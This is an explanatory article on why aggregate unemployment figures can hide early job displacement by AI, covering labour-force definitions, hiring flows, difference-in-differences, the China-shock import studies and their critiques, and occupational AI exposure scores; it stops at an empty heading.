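# Detecting early job displacement by AI that aggregate statistics hide

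## Why the unemployment rate can miss displacement

Displacement is the loss of work caused by technology or foreign trade. It includes layoffs as well as hires that employers would otherwise have made. Economists have looked for it after the spread of industrial robots, offshoring, and the growth of imports from China. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also looked for it among people whose tasks AI can do.

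Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*). But the US unemployment rate was only 4.0% in November 2026, according to official data (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

Heavy job losses in one age group, occupation or region may barely move the national unemployment rate, because it averages over some 170 million people. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal (2026) judge that AI has probably had little effect on total employment so far, but could still be creating "pockets of disruption that aren't easily visible in aggregate economic data". To look for such pockets, economists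 rank workers by AI exposure, a score for how much of the work in an occupation, industry or region AI can do or is already doing.

### What the rate counts and leaves out

Each month the US Census Bureau surveys about 60,000 households for the Current Population Survey (CPS). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) then sorts everyone aged 16 or over into one of three groups, by rules that it prints in its monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026). Anyone who did any paid work at all during the survey week is employed. A person without work is unemployed only if he or she was available for a job and had made specific efforts to find one in the preceding four weeks. (People who expect recall from a layoff need not search.) Everybody else is outside the labor force. With E for the employed and U for the unemployed,

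unemployment rate = U / (E + U).

In October 2026 that was 7.07 million divided by 170.68 million, or 4.1%.

Displaced workers can drop out of this fraction in several ways. For example, a graduate who cannot find a first job as a programmer may start a master's degree instead. He is not searching for work, so he is outside the labor force and adds nothing to U. The best-known series on young graduates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from the CPS, also leaves him out because it excludes people enrolled in school, as Poleg notes in *Graduate unemployment*.

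Other displaced workers stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate does not count them. In October 2026, 6.0 million Americans outside the labor force said they wanted a job. They included 448,000 whom BLS calls discouraged workers, who had stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available for them. Counting all 6.0 million as unemployed members of the labor force would raise October's unemployment rate from 4.1% to 7.4%. Some people are always in this position, so a rise in the adjusted rate would be a sign of trouble, but its higher level alone is not. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, made this adjustment for graduates aged 22 to 25. Including those who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the group's unemployment rate. They found no statistically significant increase in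 the rate in the summer of 2026, with or without the adjustment.

Displaced workers who take a lesser job are probably the hardest to detect, because anyone who does an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. In October 4.8 million people were working part time because their employer had cut their hours or because they could not find full-time work, 339,000 more than in September. For graduates, the New York Fed also tracks underemployment, the share of employed graduates whose occupations do not normally require a degree. In its *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, the unemployment rate was 5.6% in March 2026. By the third quarter, the latest available, unemployment had eased to 5.2% while underemployment had edged up to 42.5%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report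 by the news site FingerLakes1.com. We would expect this pattern if some graduates had stopped holding out for graduate work, but the changes are small, and the New York Fed cautions that an underemployed graduate is not necessarily in low-paid or unskilled work.

The unemployment rate can improve for reasons that have little to do with people finding work. In November 2026, the national rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Rainey reported that the labor force had shrunk by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Economists disagreed about how to interpret the figures. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because, in his view, nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Nothing in the release links the departures to AI, and retirement or lower immigration can also shrink a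 labor force. But a government that watched only the unemployment rate would have seen only an improvement.

### Hires, separations and the job that never opens

Employment is a stock, like the water in a bath, and two flows change it. Hires bring people into jobs, and separations (layoffs, but also resignations and retirements) take them out:

employment next month = employment this month + hires − separations.

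Suppose a group of firms employs 1,000 junior analysts. Thirty leave every month, mostly for better jobs, and the firms hire thirty to replace them. Then the firms find that AI can do part of the work, and they cut hiring to fifteen a month, while thirty still leave. After a year, 820 analysts remain, an 18% fall in junior employment without any layoffs.

This harms the 180 or so people whom the firms would have hired. No employer has a record of their names, they receive no layoff notice, and most first-time job seekers have too little work history to claim unemployment insurance. The CPS counts those who are out of work and searching, and BLS reported 778,000 unemployed new entrants in October 2026, about 11% of all the unemployed. But it is much harder to connect their unemployment to AI. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, point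 out that the CPS records the previous occupation of unemployed people, and that many young entrants have none. Someone who wants to be an analyst but has never worked as one is therefore missing from any unemployment rate for analysts. Some people whom employers turn away may also stay in their current job, take a different one or go back to school.

Workers also leave an age group by getting older. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 will turn 26 within a year. Employers who stop hiring 22-year-olds can therefore quickly shrink their workforce in this age group while keeping all their current staff.

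There is reason to expect that AI will reduce hiring before it causes layoffs. Fairlie and Wu, citing earlier research on job flows, note that firms may respond to a new technology in this order. Reduced hiring would fall hardest on people looking for a first job after college. The business newsletter The Daily Upside described the American labor market as "low-hire, low-fire" in June 2026, when the monthly hiring rate slipped from 3.5% to 3.2%. But it attributed the drop to employers' uncertainty about a war, and a hiring slowdown looks much the same in aggregate statistics whatever its cause.

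### How a large loss becomes a small number

In a hypothetical labor force of 100 million, 4 million people are unemployed, so the unemployment rate is 4.0%. Of those with jobs, 8 million are aged 22 to 25, and half of them work in exposed occupations. If AI reduces employment in that half by 10% over two years, the group loses 400,000 jobs. This is a serious loss for the group, and the 10% decline is roughly in the middle of the 6% to 16% range that Massenkoff and McCrory cite from research on payroll records.

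What happens to the national rate depends on where the 400,000 go:

- If every one of them searches for work and finds none, the rate rises from 4.0% to 4.4%.
- If half search and half leave the labor force, it rises to 4.2%.
- If 200,000 take jobs in shops and restaurants, 100,000 enroll in school or give up, and 100,000 keep searching, it rises to 4.1%.
- If all of them take other jobs or all leave the labor force, it stays at 4.0% after rounding.

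Job losses are even harder to detect when they happen gradually. Even in the first case, a loss that builds evenly over two years adds less than 0.02 percentage points a month to the unemployment rate. BLS publishes the rate to one decimal place, so the loss would take about six months to move the published rate by 0.1 points. The US rate varied between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026, and any household survey also has sampling error. A rise to 4.4% might attract notice, but it would not show that young workers in exposed occupations were losing jobs, and people could attribute it to interest rates or tariffs.

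None of this is evidence that such a loss has happened. It only means that a steady national rate is compatible with one.

### Shocks that need no special method

The unemployment rate would reveal large, sudden job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory consider a case in which employers lay off every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce. Aggregate unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. Among the most exposed quarter of workers, it would rise from 3% to 43%, since the laid-off tenth makes up two fifths of that quarter. For comparison, the US rate doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. A rise to 13% would be obvious without statistical techniques, as would the occupations it came from. The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic was similarly clear because unemployment jumped within weeks, leaving little room for other explanations.

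Massenkoff and McCrory also describe a milder scenario, a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce doubles from 3% to 6%. This would add about 0.75 percentage points to the national rate. People would notice a rise of that size but disagree about its cause, because an ordinary downturn can produce the same increase. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their comparison of more and less exposed workers could detect a gap of around one percentage point, so it should detect this scenario.

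Their two scenarios differ from the case of the 400,000 young workers above partly in size and partly in speed. Another difference is that the displaced workers in both scenarios become unemployed, so they are counted in the unemployment rate. Massenkoff and McCrory think AI's effects might be less like those of COVID and more like those of the internet or trade with China, which came gradually and mixed with other changes in the economy.

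### Comparing groups and checking the timing

The cause of such gradual effects is hard to identify. Yank-Jacobs points out that economists can see what happened in monthly jobs data, but not why. If employment of young programmers falls, AI may be responsible, or the whole economy may be slowing. Economists usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group more exposed to AI with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. Subtracting one change from the other cancels out anything that affects both groups equally.

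The invented figures below index young workers' employment to 100 in year 0, the last year before an AI system comes into use. Cases A and B show two possible paths for employment in the exposed group. Each gap is the exposed group's employment index minus the less exposed group's.

| Year | Less exposed | Exposed, case A | Gap, case A | Exposed, case B | Gap, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 104 | +8 |
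| −1 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 102 | +4 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 102 | 99 | −3 | 98 | −4 |
| 2 | 104 | 96 | −8 | 96 | −8 |

Between year 0 and year 2, exposed employment falls by 4 in either case while less exposed employment grows by 4, so the difference-in-differences estimate is −4 − 4 = −8.

That −8 is a relative effect, the gap between the groups, and does not by itself give the effect on the whole economy. Some people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs may have taken less exposed ones instead, and the gap then counts them twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. The gap could also understate the effect, because if AI raised unemployment equally among all workers, the subtraction would remove that increase.

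The SIEPR brief ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into fifths. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. The difference-in-differences is −0.08 points, so exposed workers have done very slightly better. Someone who saw only the first figure might have blamed AI for the whole rise. The comparison is decent evidence against a wave of layoffs in exposed occupations, but much weaker evidence about hiring, because unemployment rates by occupation mostly exclude people who never got into the occupation.

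A single before-and-after subtraction also hides when the gap opened. In an event study, economists make the same comparison separately for each period before and after the event, always against the same base year. The two gap columns of the table are event studies. In case A, the groups move together until year 0 and separate afterwards, as they should if the new system had an effect. In case B, the gap was already falling by 4 points a year before year 0. A divergence that starts before the supposed cause is called a pre-trend. If this one continued at the same rate, the gap would reach −8 in year 2 even without AI.

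Harvard economist David Deming told NPR, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that the decline in junior hiring seems to have started about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that remote work seems to him the more likely cause. An earlier trend like this weakens the case that AI caused the decline, but doesn't rule AI out. If the gap in case B had reached −15 in year 2, the earlier trend would account for 8 of those points and leave the other 7 unexplained.

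## How economists measured job losses from Chinese imports

US imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars. Over the same years, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. These trends are consistent with imports destroying factory jobs but don't prove it, because recessions and automation also reduced factory employment and there is only one national economy to observe. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) addressed this problem by comparing several hundred local economies within the US, some of which faced far more Chinese competition than others. Their study became the model for many later studies of shocks that affect some parts of a country more than others.

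### From national imports to local exposure

Their unit is the commuting zone, a cluster of US counties within which most people both live and work. The mainland United States has 722 of them. Nobody records how much Chinese competition a commuting zone faces, so Autor and colleagues divided up national import growth according to where each industry's workers were:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's US workers × growth in US imports from China in that industry) / all workers in the zone.

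Rearranging the terms makes the formula easier to read:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's workers × import growth per US worker in that industry).

This is a shift-share design. The "shift" is a national change in an industry, and the "share" is that industry's weight in the local economy before the change.

In an invented example, imports of Chinese furniture grow by $11 billion over ten years, and the US furniture industry starts with 500,000 workers. The shift is $22,000 per worker. Imports of processed food grow by $3 billion in an industry of 1.5 million workers, a shift of $2,000 per worker. Two towns each have 50,000 workers, including 10,000 in manufacturing.

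| | Furniture town | Food town |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture workers | 6,500 (13%) | 1,500 (3%) |
| Food-processing workers | 3,500 (7%) | 8,500 (17%) |
| Exposure from furniture | 13% × $22,000 = $2,860 | 3% × $22,000 = $660 |
| Exposure from food | 7% × $2,000 = $140 | 17% × $2,000 = $340 |
| Total exposure per worker | $3,000 | $1,000 |

The towns have equally large manufacturing sectors, but the furniture town is three times as exposed. In the real data, the size of a zone's manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the variation in exposure, and most of the rest came from which goods its factories made. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure grew at a rate of about $1,600 per worker per decade in a zone at the 25th percentile and $3,110 in a zone at the 75th. Among large zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least.

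The measure is a proxy for how much of a town's work went into products that China had begun to sell. A proxy is needed because shops all over the country sell Chinese sofas, not just shops in the towns that make American ones.

### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

Comparing job losses with exposure to Chinese imports would give the wrong answer if American demand was also changing. In a housing boom, for example, Americans buy more furniture, so imports from China rise but American furniture factories also hire. This makes imports look less harmful than they are.

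Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a second measure that moves with US imports from China but should not respond to US demand. Their instrument was the growth of imports from China in eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. An American housing boom does not make Germans buy more Chinese furniture, so if Germany, Japan and the United States all start importing more of it, the likely reason is that Chinese factories have become more competitive.

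The calculation has two stages:

1. Recompute every zone's exposure with the other countries' imports in place of US imports, and with local employment from ten years earlier, in case firms had already adjusted to competition that they saw coming. Use the result to predict the zone's actual exposure.
2. Relate the change in local employment to the predicted exposure, controlling for the zone's initial manufacturing share, region, education levels and dependence on routine jobs, among other things.

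The correction more than tripled the estimated job losses. With the instrument, $1,000 of extra exposure per worker was associated with a fall of 0.60 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, compared with 0.17 points without it.

The economists also checked whether the zones that Chinese imports would later hit were already losing factory jobs. These zones did better than others in the 1970s and slightly worse in the 1980s, though chance could explain the 1980s difference. This is decent evidence that the exposed zones were not simply continuing an old decline.

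The instrument still fails if something other than Chinese competition affected the same industries in all the rich countries. Demand for computers might have risen in all of them at once, or automation might have weakened the same industries in each. Dropping computers from the data raised the estimate to 0.68 points, while dropping clothing, shoes and textiles lowered it to 0.51. Autor and colleagues could not rule out automation, but they noted that manufacturing productivity grew by about 8% a year in China from 1998 to 2007, against 3.9% in the United States.

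### What happened in the exposed places

The table gives their main estimates for each additional $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade. The last column applies these estimates to the invented towns, whose exposure differs by $2,000 per worker, assuming each town has 70,000 working-age people.

| Working-age people who are | Change per $1,000 (percentage points) | Furniture town relative to food town |
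|---|---|---|
| Employed in manufacturing | −0.596 | −830 people |
| Employed elsewhere | −0.178 | −250 |
| Unemployed | +0.221 | +310 |
| Outside the labor force | +0.553 | +770 |
| Receiving federal disability insurance | +0.076 | +110 |

The first four rows cover everyone of working age, so the losses and gains balance. People on disability insurance also appear in those rows. The estimate for jobs outside manufacturing is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but shops, hospitals and builders clearly did not absorb the people who lost factory work. Any movement of people out of the affected areas was too small to detect.

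About three quarters of the decline in employment came from people leaving the labor force, whom the unemployment rate doesn't count. Suppose both towns started with 50,000 people employed and 2,500 unemployed, a rate of 4.8%, and nothing changed in the food town. Employment in the furniture town would fall by 1,080, or 2.2%, but its unemployment rate would rise only to 5.4%. If everyone who lost work had kept searching, the rate would have reached 6.8%.

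Some workers who lost their jobs moved onto disability insurance. The number of new recipients equaled about a tenth of the fall in employment, and most people who join the program stay on it until they retire or die. Total government transfers rose by $58 per resident for each $1,000 of exposure to Chinese imports. Of that, 23 cents came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

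Each $1,000 of exposure reduced the employment rate by 1.11 percentage points among people who had never attended college and 0.42 points among those who had. People without college lost almost as many jobs outside manufacturing as inside it, perhaps because the loss of factory wages reduced local demand for construction, transport and retail work. Weekly pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8%. Pay inside manufacturing did not fall measurably, but that could be because the lowest-paid workers had left, which would raise the average.

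### A steady national rate and a late answer

None of this was visible in the national unemployment rate. The BLS annual average was 5.6% in 1990, 4.0% in 2000 and 4.6% in 2007, a full point lower than in 1990. Yet between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure lost about 4.5% of its manufacturing workers relative to one at the 25th. *You Autor Know* (2025), an American Enterprise Institute article that is generally sceptical of the China research, applies the 2013 estimates to two zones that each start with 20,000 manufacturing workers. By 2007, a zone at the 90th percentile of exposure would have had about 2,700 fewer of these jobs than one at the 10th, or roughly one in seven.

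Autor and colleagues attributed a little under half of the growth in Chinese imports to Chinese supply. If their local estimates held for the whole country, that part of the growth would have moved about 0.3% of the working-age population into unemployment over 17 years. The national unemployment rate ordinarily rises and falls by several times that much over the business cycle.

China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, and import competition began to grow faster. Autor and colleagues had a draft in 2011, issued a working paper in May 2012, and published the article in October 2013, almost twelve years after China joined. By then the shock had stopped growing. The data caused part of the delay. To measure employment in small areas, they used the 1990 and 2000 censuses and then the American Community Survey (ACS), an annual household survey much larger than the CPS. They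 had to pool the 2006, 2007 and 2008 rounds of the ACS to get enough people in each zone.

### Who bore the loss

*Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) used records of individual earnings by employer to follow workers over time, which a study of places can't do. It grouped people by the industry that employed them in 1991 and tracked them from 1992 to 2007. Those whose 1991 industry later faced heavy Chinese competition earned less in total over the period, and were more likely to go on disability benefits, than those who started in other manufacturing industries.

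Losses varied widely around the average. High-wage workers changed employers with little loss of earnings, and those who left their firm were more likely to leave manufacturing. Low-wage workers tended to move to other manufacturing industries, where they again faced import competition. Autor and colleagues also found larger losses among people who had been with their employer only briefly or had worked irregularly.

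This design can't show how imports affected people who entered the workforce later, a limitation that also matters for AI. Everyone in the comparison already had a job in 1991, so it leaves out a 19-year-old whom a furniture factory would otherwise have hired in 2003.

The local effects lasted much longer than most economists would have expected in a labor market as flexible as America's. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that import competition stopped intensifying in 2010, but employment rates and income per person were still lower in exposed zones in 2019. They estimated that the shock reduced the share of the population employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points from 2000 to 2019, 55% of the total decline. The share employed in any sector fell by 86% as much, so other sectors made up very little of the loss. Cheaper goods partly compensated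 people, but even with generous assumptions about that benefit, Autor and colleagues concluded that average real income had probably fallen in many zones.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) uses comprehensive government registers to follow both workers and local labor markets from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the number of jobs in places exposed to Chinese imports more than recovered, although the share of the population with a job did not. The new jobs were outside manufacturing, and former factory workers got few of them. Most went to young adults, many of whom had been children when the shock hit, and to immigrants taking their first American job. The older workers mostly kept working but did not regain their former earnings. They also stayed where they were, and through 2019 fewer people moved into or out of the exposed areas.

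So a town can regain all its jobs even if the people who lost them don't recover. A count of local employment in 2019 would have looked like success, and only records that follow individuals show that one generation lost jobs and another filled the new ones. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, the harm would instead fall on newcomers, while incumbents would keep their jobs.

### When the comparison is valid

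Economists used shift-share designs for decades before they worked out exactly what makes them valid. The conditions for validity matter because the exposure measure combines local shares with national shifts, and either could be correlated with other causes of job loss. There are two ways to justify the design.

One is to argue that the shares are as good as random. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift, who re-estimate the China results in their *Online Appendix for Bartik Instruments* (2020), showed that a shift-share estimate is a weighted combination of simpler estimates, each using a single industry's share. (Economists often call these designs "Bartik instruments" after Timothy Bartik, who popularized them.) In the example, one such estimate compares towns that have a lot of furniture making with towns that have little. This difference-in-differences is valid only if employment in both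 kinds of town would have followed the same trend without Chinese competition. The same must hold for toys, shoes and every other industry that has weight in the combined estimate.

That is hard to believe in the China case. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A practical guide to shift-share instruments*, call industry shares "generic" because they measure a town's exposure to anything that happens to its industries. A furniture town is exposed to Chinese furniture, but also to new woodworking machines and to a fall in home building. Economists who study how robots affect employment use nearly the same shares to measure exposure to robots. If the same shares predict exposure to both Chinese imports and robots, a comparison based on the shares alone can't separate the jobs lost to imports from the jobs lost to robots.

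The other justification is that the shifts are as good as random. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) sets out this argument formally. If a lottery decided which Chinese industries became more productive, furniture towns might still differ from food towns in many ways, but the draw would not depend on those differences. With hundreds of industries in the draw, towns with high exposure would on average be like those with low exposure, so the shares could be far from random without biasing the result.

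Because import growth was not randomly assigned to industries, the argument depends on China's gains being unrelated to how American industries would have fared anyway. Borusyak and colleagues tested this by checking whether the industries with the fastest import growth had differed beforehand in wages, skill levels or investment in computers. They found no systematic differences, and most of their checks on the commuting zones also supported the assumption. The argument also requires separate shifts in imports across many industries, because with only five or ten, even randomly assigned growth could by chance be concentrated in industries that were already declining.

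Estimates can also be biased when the shares do not add up to one. Only manufacturing faced Chinese competition, so a zone with 30% of its workers in manufacturing would have higher exposure than a zone with 10% even if the shifts were random. But heavily industrial zones were probably losing jobs for other reasons too. Controlling for the total manufacturing share separately in each decade corrects for this. Autor and colleagues had controlled for manufacturing's share, but not by decade. With the full correction, Borusyak and colleagues found smaller effects, especially on total employment.

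### Why the usual margins of error are too small

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, identified a different problem, which is that standard statistical tests can find effects that don't exist far too often. They kept the real industry shares and the real employment changes in the 722 commuting zones from 2000 to 2007, but replaced the import figures with random numbers. Then they estimated the effect of these numbers on employment, and repeated the exercise 30,000 times. Because the true effect was zero, a test at the 5% level should have found a significant effect in about 5% of runs. For manufacturing employment, it found one in about 55%. Allowing for similarities among zones in the same state, as Autor and colleagues had done, reduced this only to 45%.

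The cause is that places with similar industries are not independent evidence. If furniture towns in North Carolina and Mississippi both lose jobs, the reason may be a change in the furniture business unrelated to imports. Standard formulas treat the towns as two independent observations. The towns also have nearly the same measured exposure to imports, so job losses they share for other reasons look like an effect of that exposure. The false-alarm rate was even higher, about 70%, when Adão and colleagues used 20 broad industries instead of 396 narrow ones.

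They derived margins of error that allow for this, in effect by treating industries rather than places as the independent units. For the China study, the new confidence intervals were between 23% and 66% wider. The 95% interval for the effect of $1,000 of exposure on manufacturing employment ran from −0.79 to −0.40 points before the correction and from −0.84 to −0.35 after it, or from −1.01 to −0.36 with their more cautious method. The China estimate is therefore less precise, but its interval still excludes zero, which might not be true of a weaker finding with the same design.

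### How many jobs did the country lose?

Autor and colleagues also estimated the national effect in their 2013 study by multiplying the local effect of each $1,000 in imports per worker by the national growth in imports per worker. By this calculation, Chinese imports accounted for 44% of the fall in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing between 1990 and 2007. Counting only the import growth that they traced to Chinese supply reduced the figure to 21%, or 548,000 manufacturing jobs in the 1990s and 982,000 from 2000 to 2007. According to AEI, Acemoglu and colleagues, a team that included all three 2013 researchers, later estimated a loss of 2.35 million manufacturing jobs from 1999 to 2011.

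The main objection is that comparing zones measures only relative effects. If cheap Chinese parts helped manufacturers everywhere to expand, every zone would have gained some jobs, and the comparison would miss this gain. The estimate of 1.53 million would then be too high. Autor and colleagues acknowledged that their total assumes imports changed the absolute number of manufacturing jobs. They thought this plausible because the United States imported far more from China than it exported there, so new export jobs could not have offset the losses.

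Later studies have also revised the local estimates, mostly downward. AEI assembles the case:

- In the published version of their 2018 paper, Borusyak and colleagues found an effect on manufacturing employment 55% smaller than the original.
- Bloom and colleagues (2024) reduced it by 23% with better industry codes, and by 58% when they used only the years 1997 to 2007, for which they consider the business records most reliable. They also found that growth in other sectors more than made up for the lost manufacturing jobs within the same zones.
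- Jakubik and Stolzenburg (2020) counted only the value that China itself added to its exports, since many "Chinese" goods contain foreign and even American parts. This reduced the predicted job gap between typical zones by 55%.
- Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019) added exports to China, and found that the jobs these created may have offset most or all of the losses from imports, though their estimates are imprecise.
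- De Chaisemartin and Lei (2023) allowed the effect to vary from place to place. Their estimates were too imprecise to settle even the direction, and two of the three were positive.

Applying the 55% reduction to the original calculation would cut the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs for 2000 to 2007 from 982,000 to about 440,000. AEI adds that without China, Vietnam and other countries might have sold Americans many of the same goods. It also notes that the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing fell by 1.9% a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0% a year from 1999 to 2019, with no visible break when Chinese imports surged. This last argument seems weaker to us than the others, because we would see a steady decline whether imports had no effect or took over from an earlier cause that was fading.

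Critics have cast much more doubt on the estimated national job losses than on the local ones. Most of the reanalyses still show exposed places losing manufacturing jobs relative to others, and AEI does not claim to have refuted the original research. Bertrand (2021), in a published comment on the persistence study, likewise separated the shock's role in the national decline from the question of whether extreme exposure had devastated particular communities. National estimates range from more than two million manufacturing jobs lost to roughly none once exports are included, and comparing commuting zones can't resolve this disagreement.

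## How exposure to AI is scored

Economists who studied Chinese imports could look up how fast imports had grown in each industry. No agency keeps comparable records of the work AI does, so economists give each occupation an AI exposure score. Some scores are based on judgments about what AI could do, and others on logs of what people use it for.

### From a task list to β

Most scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of them at OpenAI, used a version with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, they asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if an LLM could do this on its own, 0.5 if it would also need software built around the model, and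 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, called β, is the average over its tasks, with those O*NET classes as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

Here is the calculation for an invented occupation, an insurance claims assistant with five tasks.

| Task | Weight | Could an LLM halve the time? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to claimants | 2 | Yes, alone | 1 |
| Check claims against the insurer's records | 2 | Only with added software | 0.5 |
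| Inspect damaged property | 2 | No | 0 |
| Translate foreign documents | 1 | Yes, alone | 1 |
| Compile monthly statistics | 1 | Only with added software | 0.5 |

β = (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 8 = 4.5 / 8 = 0.56.

Eloundou and colleagues designed β to measure potential time savings, whether these help workers or displace them, so the claims assistants' score does not mean that AI will eliminate 56% of their jobs. An assistant who writes letters twice as fast might handle more claims, or the insurer might hire fewer assistants.

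Human raters and GPT-4, then a new OpenAI model, rated the tasks. They agreed on about 66% of the values that go into β. They agreed more closely on whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out. The human raters knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they were often judging work they had never done. By these ratings, 19% of American workers were in occupations where at least half the tasks were exposed.

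### Scores based on actual use

β can't show whether anyone uses AI for a task. For that, economists have turned to the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of data releases on how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's software matches anonymized conversations to O*NET tasks and sorts them by how the user and Claude divide the work. In automated use, the user hands over a task ("translate this document") or asks for it and then requests changes. In complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the user stays involved. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, list its three forms: having Claude check work, refining something together with Claude, and learning about a subject.

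The balance between complementary and automated use depends on how people reach Claude. Complementary use made up 53% of conversations on the Claude.ai website in February 2026, according to the news site PPC Land. But many companies connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), often with nobody reading each exchange. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of this business use was automated.

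Massenkoff and McCrory combined the usage data with β in a score they call observed exposure. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the formula:

value of a task = 0 if it has fewer than 100 work-related uses or a β value of 0; otherwise between 0.5 (all use complementary) and 1 (all use automated).

The occupation's score is the average of these values, weighted by each task's share of working time. With invented usage figures, the claims assistant's score is as follows.

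| Task | Share of time | Work-related uses | Type of use | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters | 30% | 5,000 | Complementary | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Check claims | 20% | 60 | Automated | 0 (too few uses) | 0 |
| Inspect property | 35% | 300 | Complementary | 0 (β value is 0) | 0 |
| Translate documents | 5% | 2,000 | Automated | 1 | 0.05 |
| Compile statistics | 10% | 400 | Automated | 1 | 0.10 |

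Observed exposure is 0.30, and β is 0.56. If people started letting Claude write the letters unaided, observed exposure would rise to 0.45 and β would stay the same. This sensitivity to changing habits is the main advantage of a usage-based score, but it also makes the score prone to sudden jumps. Another 40 uses of Claude for checking claims would take that task over the threshold and raise the occupation's score from 0.30 to 0.50.

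Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the threshold and the half weight are judgment calls, but report that occupations rank in nearly the same order under many alternatives. Their score also depends on β, which determines which tasks can count. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, concludes that a hybrid score like this isn't independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

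### The gap between potential and use

In computer and mathematical occupations, β is 94% but observed exposure is only 33%, according to Massenkoff and McCrory, who used data from August and November 2025. Complementary use counts only half, so the tasks that pass the threshold could take up anywhere from 33% to 66% of working time. The data also leave out other companies' AI, so people may be using AI for more than a third of the work it could do. For example, β rates authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen Claude do it. Pharmacies might use a different product, or legal rules might prevent them from using AI for this task.

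Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with zero exposure, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. An occupation scores zero when none of its tasks qualify, so a cook who asks Claude for menu ideas may still count as unexposed.

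Massenkoff and McCrory checked their score against the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) job forecasts for 2024 to 2034. Projected employment growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, while β alone has no such relationship with the forecasts. This is weak support for the score because, as Massenkoff and McCrory note, past BLS forecasts have added little to a simple extrapolation of trends.

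### Other ways to score occupations

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, describe two of several older scores still in use. Felten and colleagues matched AI's capabilities to the human abilities that each occupation requires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had online workers rate how suitable each occupation's tasks were for machine learning. Both scores predate ChatGPT and cover more than LLMs. The choice of score can change which workers look exposed. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed to LLMs, contrary to a similar evaluation for machine learning in general.

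Microsoft researchers built a usage-based score from about 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant in September 2024. It runs from 0 to 1, like observed exposure, but is based on a different set of users.

Different measures of exposure often give conflicting scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Frank and colleagues of a decade of measures, which found that they were only weakly correlated and that some pairs were negatively correlated. The paper also notes that O*NET describes American jobs, so Danish and British researchers have to match its occupations to their own countries' classifications, and Danish researchers had to leave out occupations without a clean match.

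### Ratings from early 2023

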